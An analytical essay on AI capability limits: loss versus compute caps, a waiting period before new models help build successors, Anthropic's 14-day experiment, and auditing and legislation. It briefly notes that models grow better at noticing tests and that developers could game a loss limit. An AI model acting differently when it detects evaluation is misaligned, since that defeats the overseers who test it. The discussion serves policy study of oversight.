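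Finished models also become harder to test as they get better at noticing tests, a trend Pachocki expects to continue. But Kaplan's combination would have worked for o3, where loss alone fails, because o3 scored well above GPT-4.5 on the capability index.

### Loss and compute compared

A loss limit does better than a compute cap on the five tests mainly because loss tracks capability more closely. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models under the same compute cap, but they don't loosen a loss limit. Kaplan agrees that loss indicates capability much better than total training compute does. This advantage matters more now that most of 2026's Claude models have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

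Low pretraining loss is less clearly necessary for a dangerous ability than fissile material is for a bomb, since o3 outperformed a model with lower loss. Reinforcement learning can also substitute for pretraining. A compute rule can count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California's does, but pretraining loss excludes that stage by definition.

Compute is much easier for an outsider to check than loss, because inspectors can count chips without seeing a model. Loss leaves no physical trace, so inspectors would have to run the base model on text its developer had not seen, then establish that the company went on to train this same model. They would also have to check that the developer had not used one of Kaplan's tricks to raise the loss. A suspiciously high loss could be a sign of such a trick, but it could also have many innocent causes.

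Auditors inside a company could do some of this work. METR's staff already have access at Anthropic, though thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Access would be a far worse problem between the United States and China, because neither government would readily let the other test its best unreleased model. A compute cap would not require such tests.

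A loss limit would also give little warning of a breach. A developer that stopped just above the limit could cross it by resuming the same training run on the same chips. A loss limit is therefore a reasonable basis for cooperation among companies that already admit auditors, but a poor one for a treaty between rivals.

### Waiting before building the next model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to limit the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

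Lawmakers would only have to decide whether a model was significantly better than the one before, not what level of capability was too dangerous. During the wait, evaluators could study the new model before it helped design its replacement.

The delay would usually be shorter than the waiting period, because researchers could go on using the previous model. If both models speed up research by a constant amount, then

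delay = waiting period × (1 − old speed / new speed).

Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. A wait of 75 days would cost the company

75 × (1 − 2 / 2.5) = 15 days.

If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would set a company back 60 days. So the rule would slow a company most after the largest jumps, when evaluators most need the time.

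A more detailed model also predicts modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a longer wait and an international deal.

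### Fourteen days at Anthropic

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Lifland estimates that following the rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

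Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's offer inadequate and assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach far more dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and Anthropic would lose less time than that because it could keep working with its older models.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company said the delay had let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is a benefit, but Lifland's model suggests the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

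Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can audit either promise. Outsiders never saw the original training date. Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

Some outside evidence supports the postponement. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The 14-day rule has no such support. It should be easier to audit than loss, though, because an evaluator could check the date a model finished training and the log of jobs that used it. Classifying those jobs would be harder, because a tool that finds errors in training code, for example, could serve both safety and capability research.

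### A legal limit on growth

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders also called for limits, but their statement contained no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Amodei did not name a bill in his essay that would impose the waiting period.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help officials check compliance. But officials would still need to choose a measure of growth, and that choice could decide which companies had to slow down. For example, between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models barely improved in loss but gained 22 points on the capability index.

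The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after the year in which Pachocki thinks the avalanche in pretraining research could arrive.
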